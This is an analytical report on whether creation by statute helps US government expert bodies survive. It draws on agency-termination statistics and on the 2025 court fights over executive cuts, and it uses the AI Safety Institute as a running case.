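# Does a Statute Keep a Government Expert Body Alive? Statutory and Executive Creation Compared

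## How expert bodies are created, funded and ended

An expert body is a government unit that mainly produces analysis, testing, audits or advice, rather than regulations or grants. In the United States, some are statutory, meaning that Congress passed a law that creates them or requires them by name. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is an example. Others are executive-created, meaning that a president signed an order to set them up, or a department head or agency decided to do so. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department started in 2023 to test advanced AI models, is one of these.

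Ending a body usually takes the same kind of act as creating it. Repealing a law requires a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, while revoking an order requires only one signature. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), a statistical study of federal agencies, adds a political reason: a statutory agency is better placed to win support on the congressional committees that write its law and fund it. One would therefore expect statutory bodies to last longer, but "created by statute" and "ended" each cover some very different arrangements.

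### The legal routes

Congress has close to complete power over federal offices. No clause of the Constitution mentions creating agencies, but courts have long found the power in several clauses taken together, and in 2010 the Supreme Court wrote that Congress has "plenary control over the salary, duties, and even existence of executive offices." The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) is a good guide to what follows from that. (The Congressional Research Service, or CRS, is itself a statutory expert body.)

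When Congress passes an act that creates a body by name, only another act of Congress can abolish it. A president may ask Congress to repeal the act, or may leave the body out of the budget request, but cannot abolish it alone, and the few court rulings on the point agree. The same rule applies within departments. In 1909 the attorney general advised that the head of the old Department of Commerce and Labor could not merge two of its bureaus, because no law allowed it.

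Congress can also put the mandate inside a larger law, which may name an office or only a task. The law on the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, establishes the Federal Emergency Management Agency within the department, so abolishing the agency would take new legislation. Other provisions give a task to the head of the department, who can delegate it to an office of his or her choice. The Federal Meat Inspection Act is the basis for federal meat inspections, but the secretary of agriculture created the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which conducts them, by memorandum in 1981. Under that arrangement, a later secretary could have given the work to a different office with another memorandum. A secretary can end an expert body created this way, but only Congress can remove the duties that the law imposes.

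Some cases are mixed. Congress has allowed the secretary of veterans affairs to merge or eliminate offices "except to the extent inconsistent with law", so the secretary can do this only to offices that no statute names. Under a similar power, the secretary of homeland security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one agency to another in 2003, and the department moved it back in 2005.

A president can create a body by executive order, a signed directive to the executive branch. The authority for the order must come from the Constitution or from a statute that gives the president a task. When Congress gives a task to the president rather than to a particular agency, the president can delegate it to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official. That president or the next can take it back at any time. A body that rests on an executive order therefore lasts as long as successive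 presidents keep the order in force.

Presidents once had a stronger tool, the reorganization plan. They sent Congress more than 100 of these plans between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, and one of them created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Under the version of the law that Congress passed in 1949, a plan took effect unless Congress voted it down, and at times the vote of a single house was enough. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional. Congress let the power lapse soon afterwards, and in 1984 it passed a statute ratifying all the plans that presidents had submitted under it. The Environmental Protection Agency, which a president created, therefore now has statutory backing. Passing a statute to establish a body that the executive already created is called codification, and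 the bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law would do this on a much smaller scale.

Department heads have created many of the offices inside their departments. A provision known as the housekeeping statute lets them issue regulations for running the department and distributing its work, and secretaries have combined it with their power to delegate to create new offices. The secretary of health, education and welfare set up an Office of Human Development Services this way in 1977. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, concluded in 1980 that the two powers together were enough. The secretary who creates such an office, or a successor, can abolish it without a vote in Congress or the president's signature.

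The executive branch has renamed the AI Safety Institute twice without needing a vote in Congress. The institute is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST (2025) told its advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", part of a campaign that Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces back to 2025. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* web page, updated the day after the order,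 describes a research unit that reports to NIST's director and that Lutnick designated as industry's main point of contact.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets separate rules for advisory committees, which bring in experts from outside the government. A committee must file a charter before it can meet, and must file again every two years. By default, it ends after two years. The president or the official who established it can renew it, and Congress can set a different lifespan by law for a committee that Congress established.

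The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains that who can end a committee depends on who created it. Committees that agencies form at their own discretion are the easiest to cut. President Clinton ordered agencies to terminate a third of them in 1993, and President Trump ordered cuts of at least another third in 2019. Four years after the 1993 order, GAO found that the total number of committees had fallen by a third, but the remaining ones had more members and costs had risen, perhaps because agencies had merged committees instead of dropping them. A committee created by executive order can end early if a president rescinds the order. A presidential order cannot terminate a committee that Congress required, and if the statute also waives the two-year limit, only new legislation can end it. Such a committee still needs an approved charter every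 two years and cannot conduct business without one.

### Authorization and appropriation

A law that creates a body does not usually fund it, because Congress handles authorizations and appropriations in separate kinds of legislation. An authorization is any statutory provision that defines the government's authority to act (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It can establish an agency or program, set its duties, and authorize Congress to provide money later, sometimes naming a sum. An appropriation provides budget authority, which lets an agency take on obligations such as salaries and contracts. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so an agency with a statute but no appropriation may be unable to pay for its work.

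The Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, but it does not require the two-step procedure of authorization and appropriation. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) points out that this procedure comes from the rules and practices of the House and Senate. Congress can therefore authorize a sum and never appropriate it. It can also fund programs for which it never authorized a sum, as it did with some Treasury Department programs, according to a 1998 Congressional Budget Office report quoted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page.

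Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the AI center for fiscal 2026, when no statute established it. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in statute and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Even if the larger authorization had become law, the center would not have received the money until Congress appropriated it.

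The form of the appropriation also matters. Some bodies have their own budget line, and the executive branch generally cannot move that money to another body without a law that allows it. A body with no line depends on the share its parent agency allots from a lump sum, and the Supreme Court has treated the division of a lump sum as a matter of agency discretion. A hostile department head can therefore shrink such a body to almost nothing without formally ending it. In Lewis's sample, 62% of agencies had a separate line, which Lewis treats as a sign of size, reasoning that large agencies are harder to kill. A separate line probably has a drawback too, since it gives a body's opponents in Congress a single figure to strike out.

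The AI center is somewhere in between. Congress specified an amount for it, which many offices don't get. But the amount is "up to" $10 million, and if the law itself uses that wording, NIST does not have to spend the full sum on the center.

### Four kinds of survival

When people say that an agency survived, they can mean its legal existence (the statute or order behind it is still in force), its function (somebody in the government still does the work), its budget, or its staff. These four often go together, but they don't have to.

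Abolishing an agency does not always end its work, as the Interior Department's science agencies show. In 1994 Republicans promised to abolish three of them, and that fall they won control of Congress. The Bureau of Mines closed, most of its functions ended, and most of its staff lost their jobs. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its people and work moved to the United States Geological Survey, so its biologists may have noticed little change beyond the agency's name. The Survey, which had been the third target, continued as before.

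Of the four, functions often last the longest. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Transportation Department to do the remaining work. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had angered members of Congress, partly with its cotton price predictions. Under President Eisenhower, the secretary of agriculture terminated the bureau and gave its functions to two other services in the department.

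The reverse also happens, and it is easier to miss. A statutory advisory committee without a current charter exists only in law. The AI center is a less extreme case. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists substantial duties, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. The center also still has its $10 million a year. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the reporter that the White House had drawn the center into an informal reporting arrangement. None of the center's six teams is hiring, according to the careers page. Nobody has terminated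 the center, but it is hard to judge from outside how much of its function is left.

Any count of terminated agencies therefore depends on which of the four things is being counted. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all change, even when its people and some of its work carry on. Lewis does not count a change of name alone or a transfer of the whole agency to a new parent. By that test, the National Biological Service was terminated in the 1990s, while the AI Safety Institute, which has had three names but has never left NIST, still exists.

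A statute can establish an expert body's legal existence and define its function. It can also authorize a budget, but authorization alone does not provide the money. Staff protections come mostly from general federal employment law, which applies to both statutory and executive-created offices.

### Six bodies compared

The table classifies six expert bodies by these criteria. GAO conducts audits for Congress, and CRS does research for it. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term, according to GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General*. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends improvements to the way agencies work, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of outside experts. Congress created four of the six, and two of those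 four closed in 1995. Six well-known cases are weak evidence of how often statutory bodies close in general, but they do show that a statute doesn't guarantee survival.

| Body | Creator | Branch | Source of money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congress, 1921 | Legislative | Its own annual appropriation | Operating |
| CRS | Congress; present form since 1970 | Legislative, in the Library of Congress | A line within the Library's appropriation | Operating |
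| OTA | Congress, 1972 | Legislative | Its own annual appropriation, until 1995 | Closed in 1995; statute never repealed |
| Administrative Conference | Congress, 1964 | Executive, independent agency | Its own annual appropriation | Closed in 1995, reopened in 2010 |
| PCAST | President, by executive order | Executive | No line of its own; support from the Energy Department | Active; the White House has asked it for a report on AI risks |
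| AISI/CAISI (now CAISSI) | Commerce Department, 2023 | Executive, in NIST | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Operating under an acting director |

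## What the survival statistics show

Political scientists have counted agency closures since the 1970s, and their larger datasets cover hundreds of statutory and executive-created bodies. In one well-known count, an agency's origin made no difference to its survival, but in a later one, statutory agencies had about half the yearly risk of closure that executive-created ones did. Much of this disagreement comes from how each researcher chose which agencies to include.

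### Kaufman's two snapshots

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman began this line of work with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies on the combined list, 27 had closed, and Kaufman found no difference in survival between the agencies Congress had created and the rest. If 94% of agencies survive whether or not Congress created them, a statute adds little protection.

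But Kaufman's snapshots from 1923 and 1973 miss most closures. As Lewis pointed out in 2002, an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 appears in neither snapshot. Kaufman could therefore count closures only among agencies that already existed in 1923, about 15% of which had closed by 1973.

Even 15% is probably too low for agencies in general. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that the older agencies mostly did core state work, which governments seldom give up. They add that Kaufman admitted a bias "heavily in favor of continuity".

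The finding about origin has the same problem. With only 27 closures split between two groups, a large difference in risk could easily go undetected. Kaufman also left out every agency outside the departments, and independent agencies may well be easier to close.

### Half the yearly risk

Lewis built a list that avoids most of these problems. It contains 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, whether or not they lasted, taken from the official manual of federal agencies and its appendix of those that have closed since 1933. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had closed. The article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%.

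A raw closure rate can't isolate the effect of a statute, because statutory agencies may differ from others in size, purpose or the politics of their time. Lewis therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate the hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model starts from a baseline risk that can change with the agency's age and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each characteristic of the agency or its surroundings. For a characteristic with coefficient b, the factor is exp(b), so a negative coefficient means a lower risk.

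Creation by legislation had a coefficient of −0.73, with a standard error of 0.14:

exp(−0.73) ≈ 0.48

A statutory agency's yearly risk of termination was thus about 48% of that of an otherwise similar executive-created agency. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The figure was 52% when Lewis excluded agencies meant to be temporary, and 39% in a smaller set of 247 agencies for which Lewis could control for budget size.

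Halving the yearly risk of closure reduces the long-run number of closures by less than half. If 40% of executive-created agencies last 15 years, a factor of 0.48 implies that about 64% of statutory ones do, since 0.40 to the power 0.48 is about 0.64. About 36% of statutory agencies would then have closed within 15 years, compared with 60% of executive-created ones.

Politics had effects of a similar size. An unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, raised the hazard by about 67%. A statute more than offset this increase, since a statutory agency under an unfriendly president had 0.80 times the hazard (0.48 × 1.67) of an executive-created agency under a friendly one.

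A statute does not make up for a full change of party control. The hazard in the model is highest when an agency's creators have lost both the House and the White House to a party that now holds the whole government. Lewis estimates that this raises the hazard by 236%, to 3.36 times the baseline. In that version of the model, a statute multiplies the hazard by 0.51, so a statutory agency in that position ran about 1.7 times the risk of an executive-created one in friendly times under divided government.

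The 236% figure may even be too low. It seems to come from adding the separate percentage effects, but the factors in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying the printed coefficients gives an increase of about 385%. Part of this increase is the effect of unified government itself, as one would expect if the main obstacle to closing a statutory body is passing a law, because a party that holds both houses and the presidency can repeal a statute much more easily.

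### A worked estimate in years

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) used nearly the same data to estimate survival time directly, which is easier to picture than a yearly risk. Its slightly shorter list has 423 agencies, 250 of which closed, and this time the article correctly gives the closure rate as 59%.

The model treats the logarithm of an agency's lifetime as a bell curve whose center depends on the agency's characteristics. The chance that an agency is still alive at age t is then

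S(t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − u) / σ]

Here u is the center of the curve, σ is its spread, estimated at 1.39, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The center u equals a constant of 2.26 plus the coefficient for each feature the agency has. A statute adds 0.49.

The simplest agency in the model has every indicator except the statute set to zero. It is permanent, has a single head, doesn't regulate anyone, and has no budget line of its own. Its median lifespan is exp(u) years. Without a statute, u is 2.26 and the median is 9.6 years; with one, u is 2.75 and the median is 15.6 years.

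The natural log of 15 is 2.71. Without a statute, (2.71 − 2.26) / 1.39 is 0.32, and 37% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the chance of lasting 15 years is 37%. With a statute, (2.71 − 2.75) / 1.39 is −0.03, which gives a 51% chance. The same steps give the figures for 50 years.

| | Executive-created | Statutory |
|---|---|---|
| Median life | 9.6 years | 15.6 years |
| Chance of lasting 15 years | 37% | 51% |
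| Chance of lasting 50 years | 12% | 20% |

The 14-point gap at 15 years agrees with the article, which reports 10 to 15 points from simulations. At 50 years, the calculation gives a gap of about 8 points, but the article reports 20 to 30.

The simulations set the other characteristics at their averages instead of zero, but that cannot explain the difference. With a coefficient of 0.49 and a σ of 1.39, the gap between statutory and executive-created agencies never exceeds 14 percentage points, whatever values the other characteristics take. The article's Cox model, with a hazard ratio of 0.54 for a statute, would give a result closer to the published range. If 20% of executive-created agencies lasted 50 years, about 42% of statutory ones would. The fifty-year figure evidently depends a great deal on the choice of model. The fifteen-year figure is more reliable and, for a new body, more useful.

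### Features that seem to matter more than a statute

Besides creating a body by law, Congress can limit the president's control over it. Lewis estimated the effect of four such insulating features. The multiplier in the table is the exponential of the coefficient and shows how many times as long the median agency lasts with that feature as without it, other things equal.

| Feature | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplies median life by | Agencies with the feature |
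|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 0.49 (0.18) | 1.6 | 42% of the list |
| Exclusion from presidential reorganization plans | 2.45 (0.77) | 11.6 | Only one ever closed |
| Budget bypasses normal White House review | 1.41 (0.52) | 4.1 | 39 |
| Party balance among appointees | 1.16 (0.55) | 3.2 | 23 |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 0.43 (0.33) | 1.5 | 59 |

On these numbers a statute is among the weaker protections, but the larger ones need a closer look.

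Exclusion from reorganization plans has by far the biggest coefficient but is the least useful of them. The excluded agencies were the cabinet departments and, in some years, the independent regulators. Only one of them, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, closed. Lewis warns that the model may overstate the effect because there were so few closures. The result mostly confirms that presidents do not abolish cabinet departments. An expert body also could not get this protection today, because the reorganization power has lapsed.

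Budget bypass is more relevant to expert bodies. Most agencies must send their budget requests through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can cut the requests before Congress sees them. Lewis coded 39 agencies as exempt from this review. They include CRS and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, but also Amtrak and other government corporations. They also include OTA, which closed in 1995. The coefficient therefore averages over very different organizations, and most of the expert bodies among them were exempt because they belonged to Congress.

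Party balance limits how many of an agency's leaders can come from one party, as at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The rule has a coefficient of 1.16, which multiplies an agency's expected life by about 3.2. But nearly all the agencies with this rule are commissions, and being a commission has a coefficient of −0.69, which halves expected life. The two coefficients add up to 0.47, so a party-balanced commission lasts about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary agency with a single head. Fixed terms bring a smaller and less certain gain, and a 2026 ruling on the president's power to remove officials has since weakened these terms.

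Neither of these two features makes an agency harder to abolish, because Congress can repeal the law behind a party-balanced commission as easily as any other law. Lewis argues that they help agencies survive by keeping their decisions close to what the middle of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. Lewis assumes this rather than testing it, since nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies. If Lewis is right, a statute may protect an agency partly in the same way, and not only by being difficult to repeal.

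Lewis found no sign that a statute mattered more under Republican presidents. He checked this to test another explanation, that presidents who want a smaller government target executive-created agencies because they are the easiest to eliminate.

### Age and the kind of executive order

The statistics also bear on an earlier disagreement about when a new body is most at risk. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), thought the risk was highest at birth and fell steadily as an agency built a clientele. Under theories of deliberate agency design, by contrast, an agency should be safest while the coalition that created it is still in power.

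Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of closure rises and then falls. In their model, a politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will be competent or faithful, and learns this mainly from scandals and visible failures, which are rare. Closing the agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse, so the politician waits until failures have mounted well past the point where closure would seem worthwhile. Few agencies close at first because there is little evidence against them. Politicians then close the bad ones, and the survivors are mostly agencies that have given them no strong reason to act.

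The data fit this fairly well. Carpenter and Lewis excluded temporary agencies, which left 398, of which 227 closed. The raw hazard of closure starts low, peaks at about five years and then declines unevenly. In a flexible version of the model, with a separate estimate for each of the first 20 years, the peak could be at either year two or year five. A second bump at 28 years probably means little, since few agencies in the data reached that age.

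The pattern holds after controlling for changes in party control, so the arrival of new presidents a few years after an agency opens does not fully explain it. A body's early survival is weak evidence of its security, because an executive-created body that has survived its first two years may be entering its period of greatest risk.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, although politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. They suggest that closing an agency costs money in the short run, since the government has to compensate staff and reassign the remaining work.

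Their most useful result for comparing origins comes from the control variables, which split executive-created agencies into three kinds where Lewis had a single category. Statutory agencies had 0.35 times the hazard of agencies that began with a president's executive order. The ratio was 0.43 for agencies that began with a reorganization plan and 0.68 for those that began with a departmental order.

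Bodies that rested on a president's order were the most fragile, and offices set up by a department head were in between. A statutory agency ran roughly half the risk of a departmental one (0.35 / 0.68 ≈ 0.52), which is the relevant comparison for the AI Safety Institute because the Commerce Department created it. Agencies created by reorganization plans did almost as well as statutory ones, which makes sense, since a plan had gone before Congress and later had the force of law.

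Corrections to the data account for some of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. The *Note on data use* (2018) for the article explains that some agencies on the original list should not have been there, and that others first coded as statutory were actually created by the executive. Miscoding of this second kind tends to make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so it probably did not produce the original estimate of about one half.

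### What the counts leave out

These statistics cover federal agencies, of which expert bodies are an unusual subset, and many expert bodies are missing from the data. Lewis excluded every agency whose sole function was to advise, along with educational and research agencies such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Programs and offices too small to appear in the manual are also missing, which might rule out a small testing center inside a larger institute. The data do include some expert bodies, among them OTA, CRS and the National Biological Service.

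The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess. Advisory committees usually expire on a schedule, which would make executive-created expert bodies look more fragile than average, but a small office with no regulatory power attracts little opposition, which may help it last. Regulatory agencies lasted longer than others in Lewis's data, so an expert body is likely to have a shorter life than the average statutory agency, with or without a statute.

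The definition of termination matters just as much, because Lewis's test also counts some reorganizations in which most of the staff keep their jobs. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, four narcotics agencies ended, and all four count as terminations even though the supporters of drug enforcement had got what they wanted. Lewis acknowledges that the data measure how long an agency's structure lasts rather than its function.

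Libgober (2020) argues that choices about what counts as a death are the main difficulty in the debate. Someone who follows Kaufman's looser approach and looks for continuity of staff and work will count far fewer deaths than someone who follows the legal entity. Lewis's estimate of a statute's effect, a factor of one half, therefore probably reflects in part how easily a department head can merge and rename executive-created offices, even where the merger does not harm their work.

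A body that keeps its name but loses its money or its people does not count as a termination. Carpenter and Lewis considered counting such cases but left them out because they thought they were rare, and that deep budget cuts often led to formal closure anyway. That may have been reasonable for the period up to 1997. But if opponents cut a body's money or staff because a statute prevents them from abolishing it, counting only formal closures will overstate the protection a statute gives.

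The estimates may also understate how much a statute protects an agency now. For most of the period, a president could abolish a statutory agency with a reorganization plan. For example, an act of Congress established the National Aeronautics and Space Council in 1958, and a reorganization plan abolished it in 1973 (U.S. Government Manual, *History of Agency Organizational Changes*, 2020). Presidents no longer have that power, so opponents of a statutory body need a law to abolish it.

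### Whether the statute is the cause

Congress chooses which bodies to legislate for, and it may choose mainly those that already have strong supporters. Those supporters could then be what keeps the bodies alive, and the statute would only be a sign of their support. If so, passing a statute for a body without supporters would help it survive much less than one would expect from the averages.

Lewis's 2004 models control for an agency's function, its size, whether a board runs it, and whether different parties held Congress and the presidency when it began. Other versions add the size of the majority, how long it had been in power and how many seats had changed hands in the last election. One includes a separate indicator for every year of creation, so it compares agencies only with others created in the same year. In the versions where Lewis reports a separate estimate for creation by statute,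 the coefficient is between 0.44 and 0.64. It is largest in the version with the year indicators, where the effect should have disappeared if statutory agencies lasted longer only because Congress created them in favorable years.

These controls cannot capture how much support a particular agency had. Two offices that opened in the same year, under the same president and with similar budgets, may differ in whether an industry or a committee chair would fight for them. Lewis concedes in a note that the ideal variable would be the degree of support from an agency's clientele, but uses the type of activity as a substitute because no such measure exists. The models therefore cannot rule out that a good part of a statute's apparent effect comes from the allies who got it passed.

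Boin and colleagues compared 63 federal organizations created in nearly identical circumstances, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, with a Democratic Congress and the same economic crisis. They followed the organizations to 2007, when 16 still existed. The 25 that Congress had created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, against 22.8 years for the other 38.

The statute's apparent advantage disappeared when Boin and colleagues controlled for the organizations' other design features. The coefficient for creation by law was 0.038, so a statutory basis had practically no effect on the hazard. This is the best evidence against Lewis's result, and it comes from a setting where political conditions at the time of creation varied much less.

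Still, I would not read too much into a number this imprecise.

The standard error is 0.397, so the 95% range for the hazard factor runs from about 0.48 to 2.3 and just includes Lewis's estimate. Boin and colleagues also used a different comparison group. They compared organizations created by law with some 30 of intermediate origin, not with those that rested on an executive or departmental order. Subtracting the order group's coefficient of 0.470 from the 0.038 for creation by law, then exponentiating, gives a hazard factor of about 0.65 for law against order. This agrees in direction with Lewis's estimate, although the order group had only eight organizations.

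In the New Deal data, a Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of the organizations that ended, so the party that had created them also closed most of them. The effect of some design features also reversed with age. Independence from any larger agency, for example, raised the risk of closure at first but lowered it after about five and a half years. Lewis's figures, which give a single multiplier for an agency's whole life, are therefore a simplification.

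None of these studies estimates the effect of codifying a body that already exists. Lewis classified agencies by how they were created, so an office that began with a secretary's memorandum and got its statute ten years later counts as executive-created. If later statutes protected such offices, the executive-created group looked safer than it would have without them. The factor of one half can serve as a rough guide to what codification might achieve, but it comes from comparing different agencies, not the same agency before and after a law.

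### Britain, where repeal is easier

Britain offers a useful check because a government there can usually repeal the law behind an agency. No separately elected president can veto a bill, and one party has held a majority in the House of Commons for most of recent history. If statutes protect agencies only because laws are hard to repeal, an agency's legal form should matter much less in Britain, and agencies should be in serious danger whenever a new party takes power.

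In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (2014), Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British public bodies from 1985 to 2008 and counted 420 terminations. Unlike Lewis, they included advisory bodies, which were the largest group. They compared these with two more substantial forms, non-ministerial departments and executive non-departmental public bodies. Non-ministerial departments are government departments set up by legislation and led by a board or director instead of a minister. Executive non-departmental public bodies have their own legal personality and carry out administrative, technical or regulatory work.

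Bodies in these two forms had about 0.54 times the yearly risk of termination of advisory bodies, with a 95% range of roughly 0.42 to 0.70. The figure is close to the American one, but it compares legal forms, and not every executive body in Britain needs legislation. The government set up the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, for example, under its own prerogative powers. Advisory bodies also rarely have a separate budget and often have little staff. Greasley and Hanretty could not find reliable figures on cost and staffing, so legal form in their model partly reflects size.

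The British result suggests that something besides the difficulty of repeal keeps agencies alive. A body with its own staff, premises and legal personality is harder to dismantle than a committee that meets a few times a year. Closing it may also reduce a government's credibility. In 2010 a new government reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, which a statute had set up after a decade of food scares. The agency survived, but lost its responsibility for food labeling and for checking that food matches its description. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

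Size may also explain part of the American result, but probably not all of it. When Lewis controlled for agencies' actual budgets, the estimated effect of a statute did not shrink. However, that test covers only agencies with budget figures, which leaves out many of the smaller offices that most resemble an expert body.

More surprisingly, a government's ideological distance from the one that had created a body made no difference to the body's risk of closure in the British data (hazard factor 1.00). Greasley and Hanretty had expected a large effect. They suggest that each party may hold back from closing the other's bodies for fear of retaliation, or that British agencies adjust to new ministers well enough to make closure pointless. If agencies do adjust in this way, they can survive a change of government by giving up some of their independence, and a survival count would not reveal that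 loss.

They also sorted the bodies by purpose. Those meant to supply expertise had 0.76 times the risk of those meant to represent a group such as consumers, but the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Regulators had 0.50 times the risk. As in the American data, regulating seems to protect a body more than supplying expertise does.

### After 1997

Nobody appears to have extended Lewis's full list past 1997, so it doesn't cover the upheavals of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have followed 142 independent federal agencies to 2011, mainly to see whether agencies that change their missions survive longer. But that group excludes offices inside departments, where most executive-created expert bodies are.

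The data for an extension exist, since the U.S. Government Manual has kept updating its list of organizational changes. It would be harder to decide how to code bodies that have lost nearly all their staff and money but never formally closed.

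## What a statute stops a president from doing, and what it does not

In the spring of 2025, four agencies that Congress had created lost almost all their staff within weeks, though none formally closed. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence on how much a statute protects a body that a president wants to eliminate. Most of the judges involved have held that a president cannot shut such a body down. It is less settled whether a president can shrink one to a fraction of its size, and the answer depends a good deal on how Congress wrote the law.

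### Leaving the body in law

A president cannot repeal a statute and can no longer abolish a statutory body through a reorganization plan. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the one-house veto, holding that an act with the force of law has to pass both houses and go to the president. When Congress renewed the reorganization power in 1984, it therefore required both houses to approve each plan in a resolution that the president would then sign. A plan was now hardly easier to pass than a bill, and the power expired at the end of 1984.

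The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive law firm and think tank, relied on this history in a May 2026 brief against the cuts. Presidents who reorganized the government always did so under acts of Congress that had expiration dates. The center concludes that without such an act, a president cannot abolish or fundamentally restructure an agency.

The administration's lawyers argue that a president may leave a body in place and remove everything the law does not require, an argument that does not rely on a power to abolish agencies. This leaves the statutory minimum, which is the smallest staff and level of activity that the executive says can meet the body's legal duties.

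Executive Order 14238, which President Trump signed on March 14, 2025, applied this approach to seven bodies, including the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute that Congress created in 1968. The order extended a policy that Trump had begun with four other agencies in February, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2025).

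Trump instructed the seven bodies to eliminate their "non-statutory components and functions" as far as the law allowed, and to cut their statutory work, and the staff who did it, to "the minimum presence and function required by law."

An office gains little from being part of a statutory agency if no law names the office itself, as the instruction on non-statutory components shows. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, for example, had an Office of Research and Evaluation. The law requires the institute to have one office for museums and another for libraries, and to support and conduct research "as appropriate". After the cuts, nobody from the research office was still at work.

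The instruction on minimum presence applies even to duties that Congress wrote into law. Agency heads had seven days to tell OMB, the White House budget office, which functions the law required "and to what extent", and OMB was to reject budget requests that conflicted with the order. The executive branch therefore decided for itself what the statutory minimum was.

The U.S. Interagency Council on Homelessness, which coordinates federal policy and advises states, reported that it needed at least 13 employees to carry out its duties. A few weeks later, its statute had not changed, but it had two employees, following a directive from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team.

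### Rhode Island v. Trump

The other three agencies in the case shrank just as fast. *Memorandum and Order*, a May 2025 court opinion published on FindLaw, gives most of the figures. The museum and library institute went from 77 working employees to 12. The Minority Business Development Agency, part of the Commerce Department, put all but a handful of its 49 employees on leave and moved the rest to other offices, leaving it with no working staff. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labor disputes, kept 10 to 15 of its more than 200 employees. Congress had funded all of these agencies for the rest of the fiscal year in a law that Trump signed the day after the order.

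Twenty-one states sued on April 4 under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. They also argued that the president had taken over powers that belong to Congress. On May 6, John McConnell, the chief judge of the federal district court in Rhode Island, found that the states were likely to win. A week later, he ordered the agencies to bring back their staff and to resume paying grants in the states that had sued.

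McConnell's injunction still allowed an agency to shrink if it gave a reasoned explanation and could keep meeting its statutory obligations. A president could therefore try to cut an agency to something like its statutory minimum, but would have to show how the remaining staff could do the work.

The government asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, to suspend the injunction during its appeal. The court refused on September 11 because the government had not made a strong showing that it would win. The next day, McConnell blocked the order at the homelessness council, which the states had added to their suit over the summer.

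On October 10, during a government shutdown, the Commerce Department sent layoff notices to 24 employees of the minority business agency. The notices cited a lack of funds and the secretary's priorities. The states asked McConnell to enforce the injunction. Before he did, Congress passed the funding law of November 12, which nullified the layoffs that agencies had carried out during the shutdown, and the department withdrew the notices.

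In the final judgment on November 21, *Memorandum and Order*, McConnell (2025) ruled for the states on every claim, set aside what the four agencies had done under the executive order, and permanently barred them from carrying it out. Four days later the First Circuit dismissed the appeal against the earlier injunction as moot, and in January 2026 the government appealed the final judgment.

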